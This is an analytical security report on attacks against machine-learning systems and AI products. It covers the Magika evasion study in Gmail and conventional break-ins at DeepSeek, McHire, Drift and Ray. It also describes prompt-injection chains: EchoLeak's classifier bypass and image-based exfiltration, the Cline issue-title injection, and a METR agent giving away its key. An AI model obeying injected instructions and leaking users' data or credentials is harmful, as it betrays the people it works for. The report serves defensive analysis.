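Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed eight attacks often cited as real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS. They left out cases that relied on human effort alone, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to write racist posts. They count an attack as real-world if it happened outside academia and somebody intended harm, and only one of the eight clearly qualifies. In that case, people in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's face recognition, then collected $77 million on false invoices. Nothing in the account suggests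 that the fraudsters computed an attack on the recognition model. Raff and colleagues think the office could have prevented much of the fraud by registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key.

Two other cases were flaws in commercial products that outsiders reported to the vendors. They found pieces of text that the antivirus product Cylance treated as signs of a harmless file, and added them to malware. For the email filter Proofpoint, they used information the product left in messages to build a copy of its model, and practised on the copy. Raff and colleagues do not report that any criminals used either method, though criminals would have had good reason to.

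The academic demonstrations in the list look less useful to a criminal. A printed pattern worn on a hat can confuse face recognition but also draws attention to the wearer. An attack on voice recognition seemed to need a room of known size and a speaker at a set distance from the microphone. Raff and colleagues also dismiss the theft of a translation model because the researchers copied only one language pair, while the commercial service supported more than 100 languages. This objection is weaker, since a thief might want only one pair.

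### Whether any attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that attackers used gradients to make the evasive phishing pages, but admit they can't prove it. A page could look the same whether the phisher blurred a logo on a guess or because a program calculated that the blur would work, so they say the only way to be certain would be to ask the phisher.

The researchers' method could also have missed gradient-based attacks. The detector was unsure about all 9,174 pages, so the sample excluded any attack good enough to make it confident that a page was harmless. The researchers also judged screenshots by eye, and many computed changes are too small for people to see. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but much weaker evidence that gradient-based attacks are rare.

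Raff and colleagues give an economic argument for the rarity of these attacks that does not depend on that search. An attacker who knows everything about a model has usually broken into the company already, and can do damage more easily in other ways. For example, someone who can alter a hospital's scans unnoticed could change the patient's record instead. Raff and colleagues rate white-box attacks as impractical against the average company, though the ratings rest on their own judgement. They make an exception for products that give customers a copy of the model, which customers can take apart. They also expect attacks on models to become the easiest option for attackers eventually if companies improve only their ordinary security.

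An attacker could have had white-box access to a model in Gmail's malware detection system without breaking in. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied how Gmail checks attachments. A quick scan looks for known malware, then a model called Magika helps identify the file type so that the system can pass the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same version, so anyone could download it and compute its gradients.

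Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers' program calculated which bytes most affected Magika's answer, tried replacements, kept the best one and repeated. It changed only bytes the file didn't need, such as those in comments, so the file still opened and worked as before. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time on each of seven common file types.

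The researchers needed further steps to get malware through Gmail. With Gmail's permission, they chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not recognise, and altered it to confuse older file-identification tools as well. They also removed ".pdf" from the file's name, because Gmail seemed to send anything with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account they controlled. The missing ending might stop some victims' computers from opening the file, although it opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux.

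Nasr and colleagues argue that an attacker should choose the gradient-based method in this case, because disguising malware from a specialised scanner is laborious. They may be right, but they measured the attack in bytes changed, which they acknowledge doesn't fully capture the effort involved. They do not report any criminal using the method. They show that a gradient-based attack on a major product was possible, and that publishing the model had removed one of the main difficulties. An attacker could also have built the tool once and used it against a very large number of Gmail users.

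Network intrusion detectors are a harder target. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a draft from March 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy point out that outsiders can't see such a detector's decisions or learn from them. An attacker can train a substitute model, but needs data like the defender's. Any change to the traffic also has to survive the software that turns it into numbers for the model, and the traffic must still do its harm. In their experiments, regularly retraining the detector, even without showing it any attacks, made gradient-based attacks less effective. These are arguments and laboratory tests, not evidence of what intruders have tried. With the Gmail study, they suggest that an attacker's success depends a lot on getting a copy of the model or building a close one.

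### Defences against an attacker who adapts

A defence that stops an existing attack may fail once attackers know about it and design a new attack around it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues tested several defences for Magika against adaptive attacks, always assuming that the attacker knew the defence's general method but not its secret details.

The first defence was to train a second, private version of Magika from a different random starting point. With a limit of ten changed bytes, attacks computed on one version worked on the other only 35% of the time, down from 90%. But an attacker can train many versions and look for changes that fool all of them, which raised the success rate to nearly that of a direct attack. Hiding exactly which parts of a file the model reads failed for the same reason. Attackers with enough substitute models succeeded more than 90%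 of the time, and could reduce the work by sending test files to find which parts mattered.

Adversarial training, which adds attacked files to the training data, worked against small changes, but attacks succeeded again once they changed more bytes than the training had covered. It also lowered accuracy on normal files from 99% to 97% when the training covered ten-byte changes, and to below 90% when it covered 15-byte changes. Even a small drop affects many people when a service handles billions of emails. The researchers also tried a published defence that trains the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. It helped at first but became less effective as the attacker trained more models.

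The defence they chose scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before Magika reads them, using one round of a standard encryption method. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has since put this defence into Gmail. It would not stop an attacker who obtained the private model and its key, and very large changes to a file can still confuse the model. The researchers aimed to make Magika hard enough to attack that it was no longer the weakest part of the system.

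In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke many published defences for language models with adaptive attacks, using both automated methods and human attackers. A defence's published success rate isn't very reliable unless the people who tested it also tried to get around it.

### From detectors to language-model products

The phishing study *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is a better guide to attackers' methods than to their targets. The phishers it describes did attack a model, using blurred logos and missing names, though a company with an AI assistant could misread the title to mean that real attackers leave models alone.

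Simple manual attacks should be even easier against a language model. The contest winners needed to know a lot about web-page code, whereas anybody who can write an email can attempt a prompt injection. A chatbot also replies, so a person with an account can see at once what worked. But the outsider who wants the payroll file can only email the assistant's users, and won't see how the assistant reacts unless it sends something back, much like a phisher facing a hidden detector.

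The rewards also differ. A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to fool a person, and the user study suggests that evasive pages are worse at this. But if the assistant can send attachments without approval, the outsider could use a prompt injection to get the payroll file without the clerk noticing.

Gradient-based attacks may carry over better than the older field evidence suggests. The method that fooled Magika was originally designed to attack language models by computing a string of text to add to the end of a request. If the assistant's model is public, the outsider could compute such a string on a copy, as the researchers did with Magika. The outsider would still have to guess the system prompt. A plainly worded request might also work just as well and look less odd to the mail filter.

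## Break-ins to AI products through conventional components

In the payroll example, the cheapest attempt was the $50 search for exposed storage. People have got into real AI products through an open database, a default password and stolen keys. Some were criminals, and others were researchers who reported what they found.

| Case | Who got in | What let them in |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's database | Researchers | No login |
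| McHire recruiting chatbot | Researchers | A default password and a missing permission check |
| Salesloft Drift | Criminals | Tokens stolen from the chatbot's supplier |
| Storm-2139 | Criminals, according to Microsoft's lawsuit | Customers' stolen keys |
| ShadowRay | Criminals | A control panel with no login |
| Video-processing service | Microsoft's AI red team | An outdated library |
| Token-length side channel | Researchers | The size of encrypted messages |

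### An open database and a default password

In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek was attracting attention for its R1 model, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz checked which of DeepSeek's systems anyone could reach from the internet. They found about 30 public web addresses, most of which led to harmless things such as the chatbot page and the documentation. They then checked less common ports, the numbered channels through which a server accepts connections, and found a database that required no login, all within minutes according to Wiz.

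The database held more than a million log entries in plain text, including users' chats, secret keys and details of internal systems. Anyone who found it could run commands on it from a browser. Depending on the settings, they might also have been able to read passwords and files on the server, but the researchers did not test this. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz does not say whether anyone else found it first.

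The McHire case gives a better comparison between attack paths because the researchers tried attacking the model first. McHire is a recruiting website used by 90% of McDonald's franchisees, where applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. Ian Carroll and Sam Curry became curious about it after reading complaints about the bot's nonsensical answers, as they explain in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh). They applied for a job and tried a prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, apparently because the bot could give only preset replies.

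They then found a login page for restaurant owners, with a small link for Paradox staff. They logged in with "123456" as both username and password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant. According to Communications of the ACM, Paradox had set up this account in 2019.

The test restaurant had no real applicants, so the password alone did not expose anybody's data. But when the researchers opened their own test application, they noticed that their browser requested it by a number, which was a little over 64 million. They requested a lower number and received another applicant's contact details and a token for logging in as that person and reading their chats. The server had not checked whether they were allowed to see the record, a flaw called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

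The widely reported figure of 64 million applicants is an estimate, based on this numbering, of how many records an attacker could have reached. Computing's *McDonald's AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants' details* reports that the researchers viewed about seven records, five of which contained personal data. Paradox disabled the password within two hours of their report and confirmed the next evening that it had fixed both flaws. The company called the lapse an isolated incident, but Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, pointed to other recent breaches involving Paradox employees in Vietnam.

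### Tokens stolen from a supplier

Drift, a Salesloft product, powers AI chatbots on many corporate websites. It connects to other services its customers use, such as Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own customers. These connections use OAuth tokens, strings of characters that let one service read data in another without asking for a password each time. Anyone who steals a token can also read that data without a password.

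The attackers, whom Google tracks as UNC6395, started with conventional systems rather than the chatbots. CyberScoop reports that they had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies store code, as early as March 2025. Over several months they downloaded code and added a guest user. They later got into Drift's cloud hosting at Amazon and took the tokens. Salesloft did not explain how they had entered the GitHub account, as Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* points out, so its description of the attack path lacks the first step.

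Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services. Larsen and colleagues, who investigated the thefts for Google, think these credentials were the main aim. The attackers also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that customers had connected to Drift. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

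On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect the two products but did not mention the token theft. That omission mattered because cancelling the tokens did not protect passwords and keys in the data the attackers had already copied. Google told customers to search their records for such secrets and replace them.

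Salesloft said the thefts did not result from a weakness in Drift, according to SecurityWeek. This is partly fair, since nobody seems to have tricked a chatbot or exploited its code. But the attackers could reach so many companies because they found the tokens in Drift's own hosting. If an outside supplier runs the payroll company's assistant and keeps the tokens for the company's mailboxes, a thief who breaks into the supplier could read the payroll clerk's email without writing a prompt injection.

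### Stolen access to a model

Some attackers want the model's output and can get it by using somebody else's account. In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed people using its customers' keys, which identify a customer's software, to generate prohibited images on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which companies rent OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a criminal group stole keys from several customers and built a service that used them. These are one side's claims in a civil lawsuit.

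According to the complaint, the group offered a simple program that let users generate images without knowing how to write code. A user typed a description of an image, and a relay server forwarded the request to Microsoft with a stolen key attached. Users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into people who created the tools, people who adapted and supplied them (often for payment), and people who used them.

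Microsoft gives slightly different accounts of how the group got the keys. Its public statement says that members collected exposed credentials from public sources. The complaint, filed the same day, says it is unknown how they obtained all of the keys, but adds that developers sometimes leave keys in code they publish and that criminals write programs to search for them. Public exposure probably explains some of the thefts, but perhaps not all.

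The service's content filters still applied to anyone using a stolen key. Microsoft alleges that the group's program tried to stop the service from rewriting users' requests, and that it helped members learn how to get past the filters by reporting which requests they rejected. Making the prohibited images therefore took both a conventional theft and a way around the AI safeguards. A key was enough for three other users, named only as "Does", who got in but did not appear to create prohibited content.

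Microsoft sued in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website that the group relied on. Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the operation and led members to blame one another. It advises customers either to check code for keys before publishing it and replace keys regularly, or to switch to logins that give each account a defined role.

### Hijacked computing power

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across a group of computers, called a cluster. Users send it programs to run, called jobs. Until November 2025, Ray did not require a login to submit jobs, so anyone who could reach a cluster's control panel over a network could run their own code on the cluster.

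Researchers reported Ray's missing login as a vulnerability in 2023, along with four other flaws. Anyscale, which develops Ray, said in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had fixed four of the five and regarded them all as bugs, not vulnerabilities. The missing login was by design, because the documentation tells users to run Ray only inside a strictly controlled network. The public vulnerability database OSV rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity in its entry *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) and also marks it as disputed.

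Many users put Ray on the open internet anyway. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by late 2023. The security company Oligo disclosed the campaign in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. The attackers used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency, and stole secrets and data from AI systems running on them. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second wave by different attackers. Oligo found it in November 2025, but it may have begun in September 2024.

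The second group looked for clusters with powerful Nvidia processors and used Ray's own scheduling functions to spread from one computer to the next. They limited their use to about 60% of capacity so that owners would be slower to notice. They also shut down rival groups' mining programs. The code-hosting site GitLab removed their account on 5 November, but by 10 November they had moved to a repository on GitHub. When GitHub took it down a week later, they opened another the same day.

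Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some of the servers are decoys set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only an unspecified portion as vulnerable or compromised, so the figure is not a count of break-ins.

Three days after Oligo published its findings, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced that Ray could now require a secret token from anyone using the control panel. The protection is off by default. Somebody registered that default as a new vulnerability, but the cataloguing authority rejected it, partly because of the developer's stated security model, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). Anyscale said in a later post that it was working to turn the protection on by default.

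A company that runs Ray therefore can't rely on updates alone. It must itself keep the control panel off the internet and turn on the token. A vulnerability scan that only checks version numbers against a list of repaired flaws could miss the problem, because the same version can be safe on one network and open to anyone on another.

### An outdated video library

An attacker who takes over a popular library can add malicious code to it, and some types of model file can run code as soon as a program opens them. A library can also be dangerous without being tampered with. For example, Microsoft's AI red team found that the video-processing service mentioned earlier used an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for reading and converting video.

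Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the test from the perspective of a malicious user who can upload files. The team first scanned the services the application used and found the outdated FFmpeg, then made a malicious playlist file. An ordinary playlist of this type lists the addresses of a video's pieces rather than containing the video itself, and a program that opens it fetches whatever is at those addresses.

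This made the file suitable for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to request an address that the attacker can't reach directly. A company's internal systems often trust requests from its own servers more than outside requests. The red team uploaded the file and checked the service's response for details of internal resources. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the flaw could have given an attacker access to such resources and greater privileges, but they do not say what the team reached.

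The developers updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw, and moved it into an isolated environment with no access to network resources. The isolation should also limit the damage if someone finds another flaw of this kind.

The red team recorded the attack as three techniques, all from ATT&CK, the catalogue for conventional systems. Testing only the model would not have found the flaw, because the attack did not depend on how the model answered. That the product was an AI service mattered mainly because it accepted video from strangers, as many websites without AI also do.

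### Reading encrypted replies from their size

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many chat services send each token as soon as the model produces it, so the user can start reading. Encryption hides the characters in each message but may leave its length visible. An attacker can then exploit this token-length side channel by watching the network traffic, perhaps from the same wireless network, working out the length of each token in order, and guessing which text fits the pattern.

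Suppose a health chatbot replies, "Your test was positive," and each word is one token. The token lengths are 4, 5, 4 and 9 characters, including the space before every word but the first. An observer who knows how such chatbots usually talk might guess the first three words. But "negative" is as long as "positive", so the lengths would not reveal the result. Longer replies give the observer more context for choosing between possible wordings.

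Bullwinkel and colleagues credit Weiss and colleagues with finding this side channel in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. They write that an attacker could accurately reconstruct encrypted replies, though they give no success rate. The leak comes from how the service sends text, so training the model differently would not fix it. The service has to send text differently, for instance by adding random padding to each message or sending several tokens together.

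### What the AI added

AI mostly raised *V*, the value of the goal to the attacker in the formula from the discussion of attack paths. It had less effect on how hard it was to get in. An open database is about as easy to find at an AI company as anywhere else, but DeepSeek's contained conversations, in which people may reveal far more than they would on a form. McHire's records included chats and job applicants' personality tests, though an ordinary recruiting site with the same flaws would have exposed most of the same contact details.

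Ray clusters attracted attackers because of their hardware. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of renting one Nvidia A100 processor at $3 to $4 an hour, so a hijacked cluster with eight of them, running nonstop for 30 days, would cost its owner about $17,000 to $23,000. The attackers may earn much less than that from mining, but the owner pays for the hardware. In the Storm-2139 case, the attackers wanted the model itself.

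Wider permissions may matter more as companies connect assistants to more of their systems. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, says that companies eager to make AI useful connect it to everything and stop limiting each account to the access it needs. An intruder who gets the assistant's credentials can then reach many systems at once. His example is Drift. But other business software also relies on OAuth tokens, and thieves could have used tokens from a Salesforce connection without a chatbot in much the same way.

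### Counting break-ins by cause

Van Tuyl, who leads more than 50 security consultants at SpecterOps, says that they mostly find old mistakes in AI systems and that prompt injection is the biggest new problem. He gives no figures. SpecterOps specialises in attacks that move from one account to another, so its clients may be more likely than others to have weaknesses that allow such attacks. Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, but Bullwinkel and colleagues present only five case studies, and only the one on the video service is about a purely conventional flaw. They chose the five to illustrate different lessons, so the proportion doesn't show how common such flaws are.

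Public incident databases have a different problem because their totals depend on what counts as an AI incident. The McHire case appears in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 1179* and in the OECD's incident monitor as *McDonald's AI Hiring Bot Exposes Millions of Applicants' Data* (2025). The OECD entry classifies it as an AI incident because an AI chatbot had collected the data, but attributes the access to a weak password. Under this rule, a count of AI incidents by cause would put McHire in the conventional total, while a count limited to model failures would exclude it.

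Conventional break-ins are also easier to notice than prompt injections. The Drift attackers deleted some traces of their searches, but the logs survived, and Google could give customers a list of network addresses and program names to look for. A prompt injection may leave only a record of an assistant opening a file and sending an email, which it routinely does with the user's permission.

A difference in detection rates can distort counts of break-ins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers break into 100 AI products, 60 through conventional components and 40 through the model. If defenders discover half of the conventional break-ins but only a tenth of the others, they will report 30 conventional break-ins and 4 through the model, making the conventional share look like 88% instead of 60%. Publicity can have the opposite effect, since an unusual attack on a model is more newsworthy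 than another stolen password.

Recording a single cause per incident also hides how attackers combine weaknesses. In the Storm-2139 case, an analyst could reasonably record either the stolen keys or the filter evasion as the cause, and would then undercount the other kind of weakness. In the Drift case, the earliest known step is access to a GitHub account, and Salesloft's description of the incident leaves out how the attackers gained it. A more useful count would list every known step and mark the unknown ones.

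## Attacks through the model, and chains that join both kinds of weakness

In the invented figures, the outsider's prompt injection costs $200 and requires no account at the company. It can be the easiest way to reach the payroll file if the assistant reads text that outsiders can write, has permissions the outsider lacks, and can act on what it reads. The injection against McHire's recruiting bot apparently failed because the bot couldn't act on what it read.

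### How an injection works inside a product

Suppose the payroll clerk asks the assistant to summarise this week's messages about salaries. The assistant's software searches her mailbox and combines the passages it finds with the system prompt and her question in one long prompt. If the outsider's email is among the results, its hidden instructions end up in the same prompt as hers. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the model receives the prompt as a single sequence of tokens and can't reliably tell whose instructions matter. The model may then request the payroll file, and the software opens it because the clerk is allowed to.

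Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has authority to act for one person, and someone else tricks it into misusing that authority. The permission check on the payroll file works correctly but doesn't stop the attack, because it tests only whether the clerk may open the file.

In ordinary software, developers can often prevent this by making each request carry the permissions of whoever made it. That is hard with a language model because its output doesn't record which sentence in the prompt led to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text can output anything, including any private information in the same prompt. They expect better training and input checks to reduce the risk without removing it.

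Fabian and Rosenblatt compare attacks on AI to social engineering (manipulating people) because the attacker tries to persuade a model instead of looking for a flaw in code. Conventional exploits tend to work the same way every time, but a model may ignore one wording and follow another, so the attacker keeps trying new wordings until one works.

Unlike a clerk, the assistant probably can't phone the finance director to check an odd request, or warn colleagues afterwards. An outsider who can buy the same product can also practise on their own copy, and wording that works there may work at many other companies.

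### One email to Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, like the assistant in the payroll example, answers employees' questions using the email and files they can open. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of this information by sending an employee a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step, based on Aim Labs' report.

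Copilot had a classifier that looked for injected instructions. The researchers got past it by phrasing the email as an ordinary request to the employee, with a line asking the reader not to mention the email. The attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and its software retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and put sensitive details into a web address in its answer.

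Copilot couldn't send email, so the researchers needed another way to get the details out. Copilot's software removed ordinary links to outside sites but missed links written in a less common format. The employee would still have had to click such a link. An image address didn't require a click because the employee's program tried to load the image as soon as the answer appeared. The request for the image contained the stolen details.

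Another defence let the program load images only from a list of approved sites. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the researchers sent the data through that service.

Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published it, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a deployed AI product. On the day of publication, Willison called it an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. The new part seems to be that the victim didn't have to click on anything, though they did have to use Copilot.

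The injection gave the attacker access to the data, and ordinary weaknesses in how the product handled links and images let the data out. According to Willison, vendors usually fix attacks like this by blocking the route the data took. This stops the known attack but leaves the model just as likely to follow injected instructions, so the next researcher only has to find another route.

Reddy and Gujral also suggest labelling text from outside the company and telling the model never to follow instructions in it, but the model may not reliably follow that rule either. Microsoft reportedly added an option to stop Copilot from using outside email in some situations. This is a firmer boundary, but Copilot may then miss useful information. Willison is sceptical of products that claim to catch 95% of injections, because an attacker can reword the attack and try again.

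EchoLeak was a demonstration, as are most known attacks of this kind. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents (models that can use tools to carry out a task) in four different ways within ten days that July. These results show that the weakness is still common, but they reveal little about how often criminals use it.

### From a prompt to running code

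Longer attacks usually go through several stages. The attacker gets in, finds out what is there, gains more privileges, and steals something. A weakness in the model can help at one stage and a conventional weakness at the next.

Bullwinkel and colleagues briefly describe a Microsoft exercise of this kind. The red team first found out which internal functions the product had by prompting it in languages that are rare in training data. It then used indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions. Finally, the team ran the script, which took private user data. The team wrote all the prompts by hand, without computing any gradients.

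The first two steps exploited the model. The last one also needed a product that ran the model's code with access to user data, which is a conventional design mistake. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say how Microsoft fixed it. Isolation, which Microsoft used for the outdated video library, would be an obvious choice too.

### The Cline release

In early 2026, people acting without permission, possibly criminals, seem to have used a longer chain against Cline, an open-source coding assistant. The researcher who found the weakness and the company have published detailed accounts.

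On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an AI agent, based on Claude, to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can post. The software copied each issue's title into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) showed that an attacker could put instructions in a title and get the agent to install and run the attacker's code. This worked in every test on his own copy of the project.

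According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), the agent's job could read the project's code and edit issues but had no permission to change the code. However, it shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. A cache stores files from earlier jobs so that later ones run faster.

An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then add altered files under the same names. The nightly job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code in an environment that held Cline's publishing tokens. The tokens for publishing test versions could also be used to publish the main versions.

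This path to attacking Cline had recently become easier because of a change GitHub made without Cline's involvement. Until November 2025, Khan writes, GitHub deleted excess files from a cache only once every 24 hours, which made them much harder to replace. GitHub then began deleting them as soon as a cache exceeded 10 gigabytes.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the service it uses to distribute its command-line program. On 17 February somebody used the token that was still valid to publish an altered version of the program.

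The altered version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, without asking the user. Rizwan calls it benign and says nobody's data was taken. An attacker could have used the same token to deliver something much worse to everyone who installed the update.

Nobody has proved how the thief got the token. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm this. *Incident 1680* in the AI Incident Database also says only that an attacker "reportedly" exploited the prompt injection. Cline's mistake with the token is better established, because the company admitted it. Without that mistake, the token would have been useless by the time somebody published the altered version.

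### When the conventional weakness comes first

A chain can also run in the reverse order. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported a theft from one of its researchers' machines. In March 2026 the researcher was running AI agents on a rented server, with a dashboard that was supposed to require a Google login. The researcher had built the dashboard with AI-written code, and a flaw in that code silently turned the login off, leaving the dashboard open to the internet for several days.

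METR suspects that the attackers found it by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI. They asked one of the agents for the secret key it used to access its model, and got it. They also set up persistent access to the server. Over three weeks, they used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

METR didn't notice sooner because it often runs very large tests, and the key had no spending limit. METR found no evidence that the attackers reached sensitive data. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive, so restricting permissions limited the damage.

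An attacker with this much access might have found the key without asking an agent, but the agent made the search easier.

Two cases from 2025 also started with conventional software. In one, somebody tampered with the extension for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. In the other, attackers compromised Nx, a package that programmers use to build software, and their malware used AI assistants already installed on the victims' machines. Malware on the same machine as an assistant can give it instructions directly instead of hiding them in an email, so an installed assistant may be useful to an intruder even if no outsider can send it a message.

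The table compares four of the chains. It treats publishing the altered program and spending the credits as the equivalent of taking data out.

| Stage | Microsoft's exercise | EchoLeak | Cline | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Not described | AI: an email the classifier missed | AI: an issue title (presumed) | Conventional: a login that turned itself off |
| Finding out what is there | AI: prompts revealed internal functions | AI: Copilot found the sensitive details | Conventional: the project's setup was public | Conventional: lists of new websites (suspected) |
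| Gaining authority | AI: the model wrote a script | AI: Copilot used the employee's access | Conventional: a shared cache and powerful tokens | AI: the agent gave away its key |
| Taking something out | Conventional: the product ran the script | Conventional: links, images and a Teams service | Conventional: a token nobody had cancelled | Conventional: a key with no spending limit |

The last stage was conventional in all four cases. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a plausible reason is that a model only produces output, and other software has to turn that output into a message, a payment or a published program. Defenders can therefore often interrupt an attack at this stage without making the model harder to manipulate.

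### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Sinha and colleagues argue for joint red teams on the grounds that a system's security can differ from that of its components. Components that are secure on their own can be vulnerable together because of how they interact, and with the right controls it is possible to build a secure system from insecure components. They cite earlier work on dependable computing for both points and don't demonstrate either, but the payroll assistant can illustrate each.

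Suppose the company tests the assistant's functions separately. One only reads the clerk's email, including messages from strangers. Another opens only files that the clerk may open. A third sends messages in her name, as she wants it to. All three pass. Together, they let a stranger use an email to make the assistant open the payroll file and send it away, even though no single function has a fault that its developers could fix.

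Testing combinations takes much more work. An assistant with ten tools has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the EchoLeak chain needed several features at once. The company may not choose the combination, either. Willison points out that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to AI systems, encourages users to mix tools from different suppliers, and no single supplier can check the result.

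A connection can also be easy to overlook. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports on a flaw that Check Point Research found in ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs code in a container, a closed-off environment that can't contact other users' containers or connect directly to the internet. But all the containers could fetch software from the same internal server and attach notes to the software stored there. One account's container could read notes left by another's.

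The researchers used the notes to pass instructions in one direction and stolen data in the other. The victim still had to open a shared conversation or use a prompt from the attacker, which told ChatGPT to check the notes. In the demonstration, ChatGPT read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker while answering the victim's question as usual. OpenAI has closed this route. The leak came from combining two sensible precautions, separating the containers and giving them a common source of software.

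Suppose the payroll company assumes that its model will follow any instruction it reads, so it uses ordinary software to track whether a session has included text from outside. Once a session has, the software blocks it from opening the payroll folder, sending anything outside the company or loading outside images. The clerk then has to start a new session to work on payroll. The outsider can still fool the model, but can no longer get the payroll file by doing so.

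This protects the file from one kind of theft, and only if the software correctly recognises outside text. The outsider could still make the assistant tell the clerk that the finance director wants the file sent to a new accountant. If the clerk believes it, she may send the file herself. A system built from insecure parts can therefore be secure against one attack but still vulnerable to others that use the same parts.

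### Two rules for limiting what an agent can do

Since nobody can test every combination, some security specialists suggest limiting which abilities an agent has at the same time. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid giving an agent what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find the data and send it out.

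Meta's Agents Rule of Two, also from 2025, is similar but broader. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities in the same session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval.

The difference matters if the outsider wants money rather than the file. Suppose the assistant can edit the payroll spreadsheet but cannot contact anyone outside the company. It lacks one part of the trifecta, so Willison's rule, which is meant only to prevent data theft, doesn't flag it. An email containing injected instructions could still get the assistant to replace a worker's bank details with the outsider's, and the company would send the money on payday. The Rule of Two covers this case because editing the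 spreadsheet changes data.

Both rules depend on recognising what an agent can do. A company might have decided that Copilot could not communicate externally because it couldn't send email, but EchoLeak got data out through an image. Willison warns that loading an image or offering a link can be enough to leak it. A company could have misjudged the ChatGPT containers in the same way, because they had no direct internet access.

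It can be just as hard to tell whether input is trustworthy. If the payroll company lets the assistant act only on internal email, the outsider can steal a junior engineer's password and email the assistant from that account. The engineer can't open the payroll file, but the clerk's assistant can. This attack combines conventional password theft with prompt injection, and the assistant's designers may have dismissed both because neither is enough alone. The agents on the METR researcher's server were also supposed to take instructions only from people who had logged in. When the login system failed, strangers could write to them, although nobody had changed the agents.

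In the Cline case, the issue-sorting agent read strangers' text and could run commands, but it had little access to anything sensitive apart from a key for its model. A developer who checked only that agent's permissions might have concluded that it had two of Meta's three abilities. The publishing tokens belonged to another job, which the attacker could reach through the shared cache. The developer would have had to apply Meta's rule to both jobs together, because the agent's job could change files that the other job would run.

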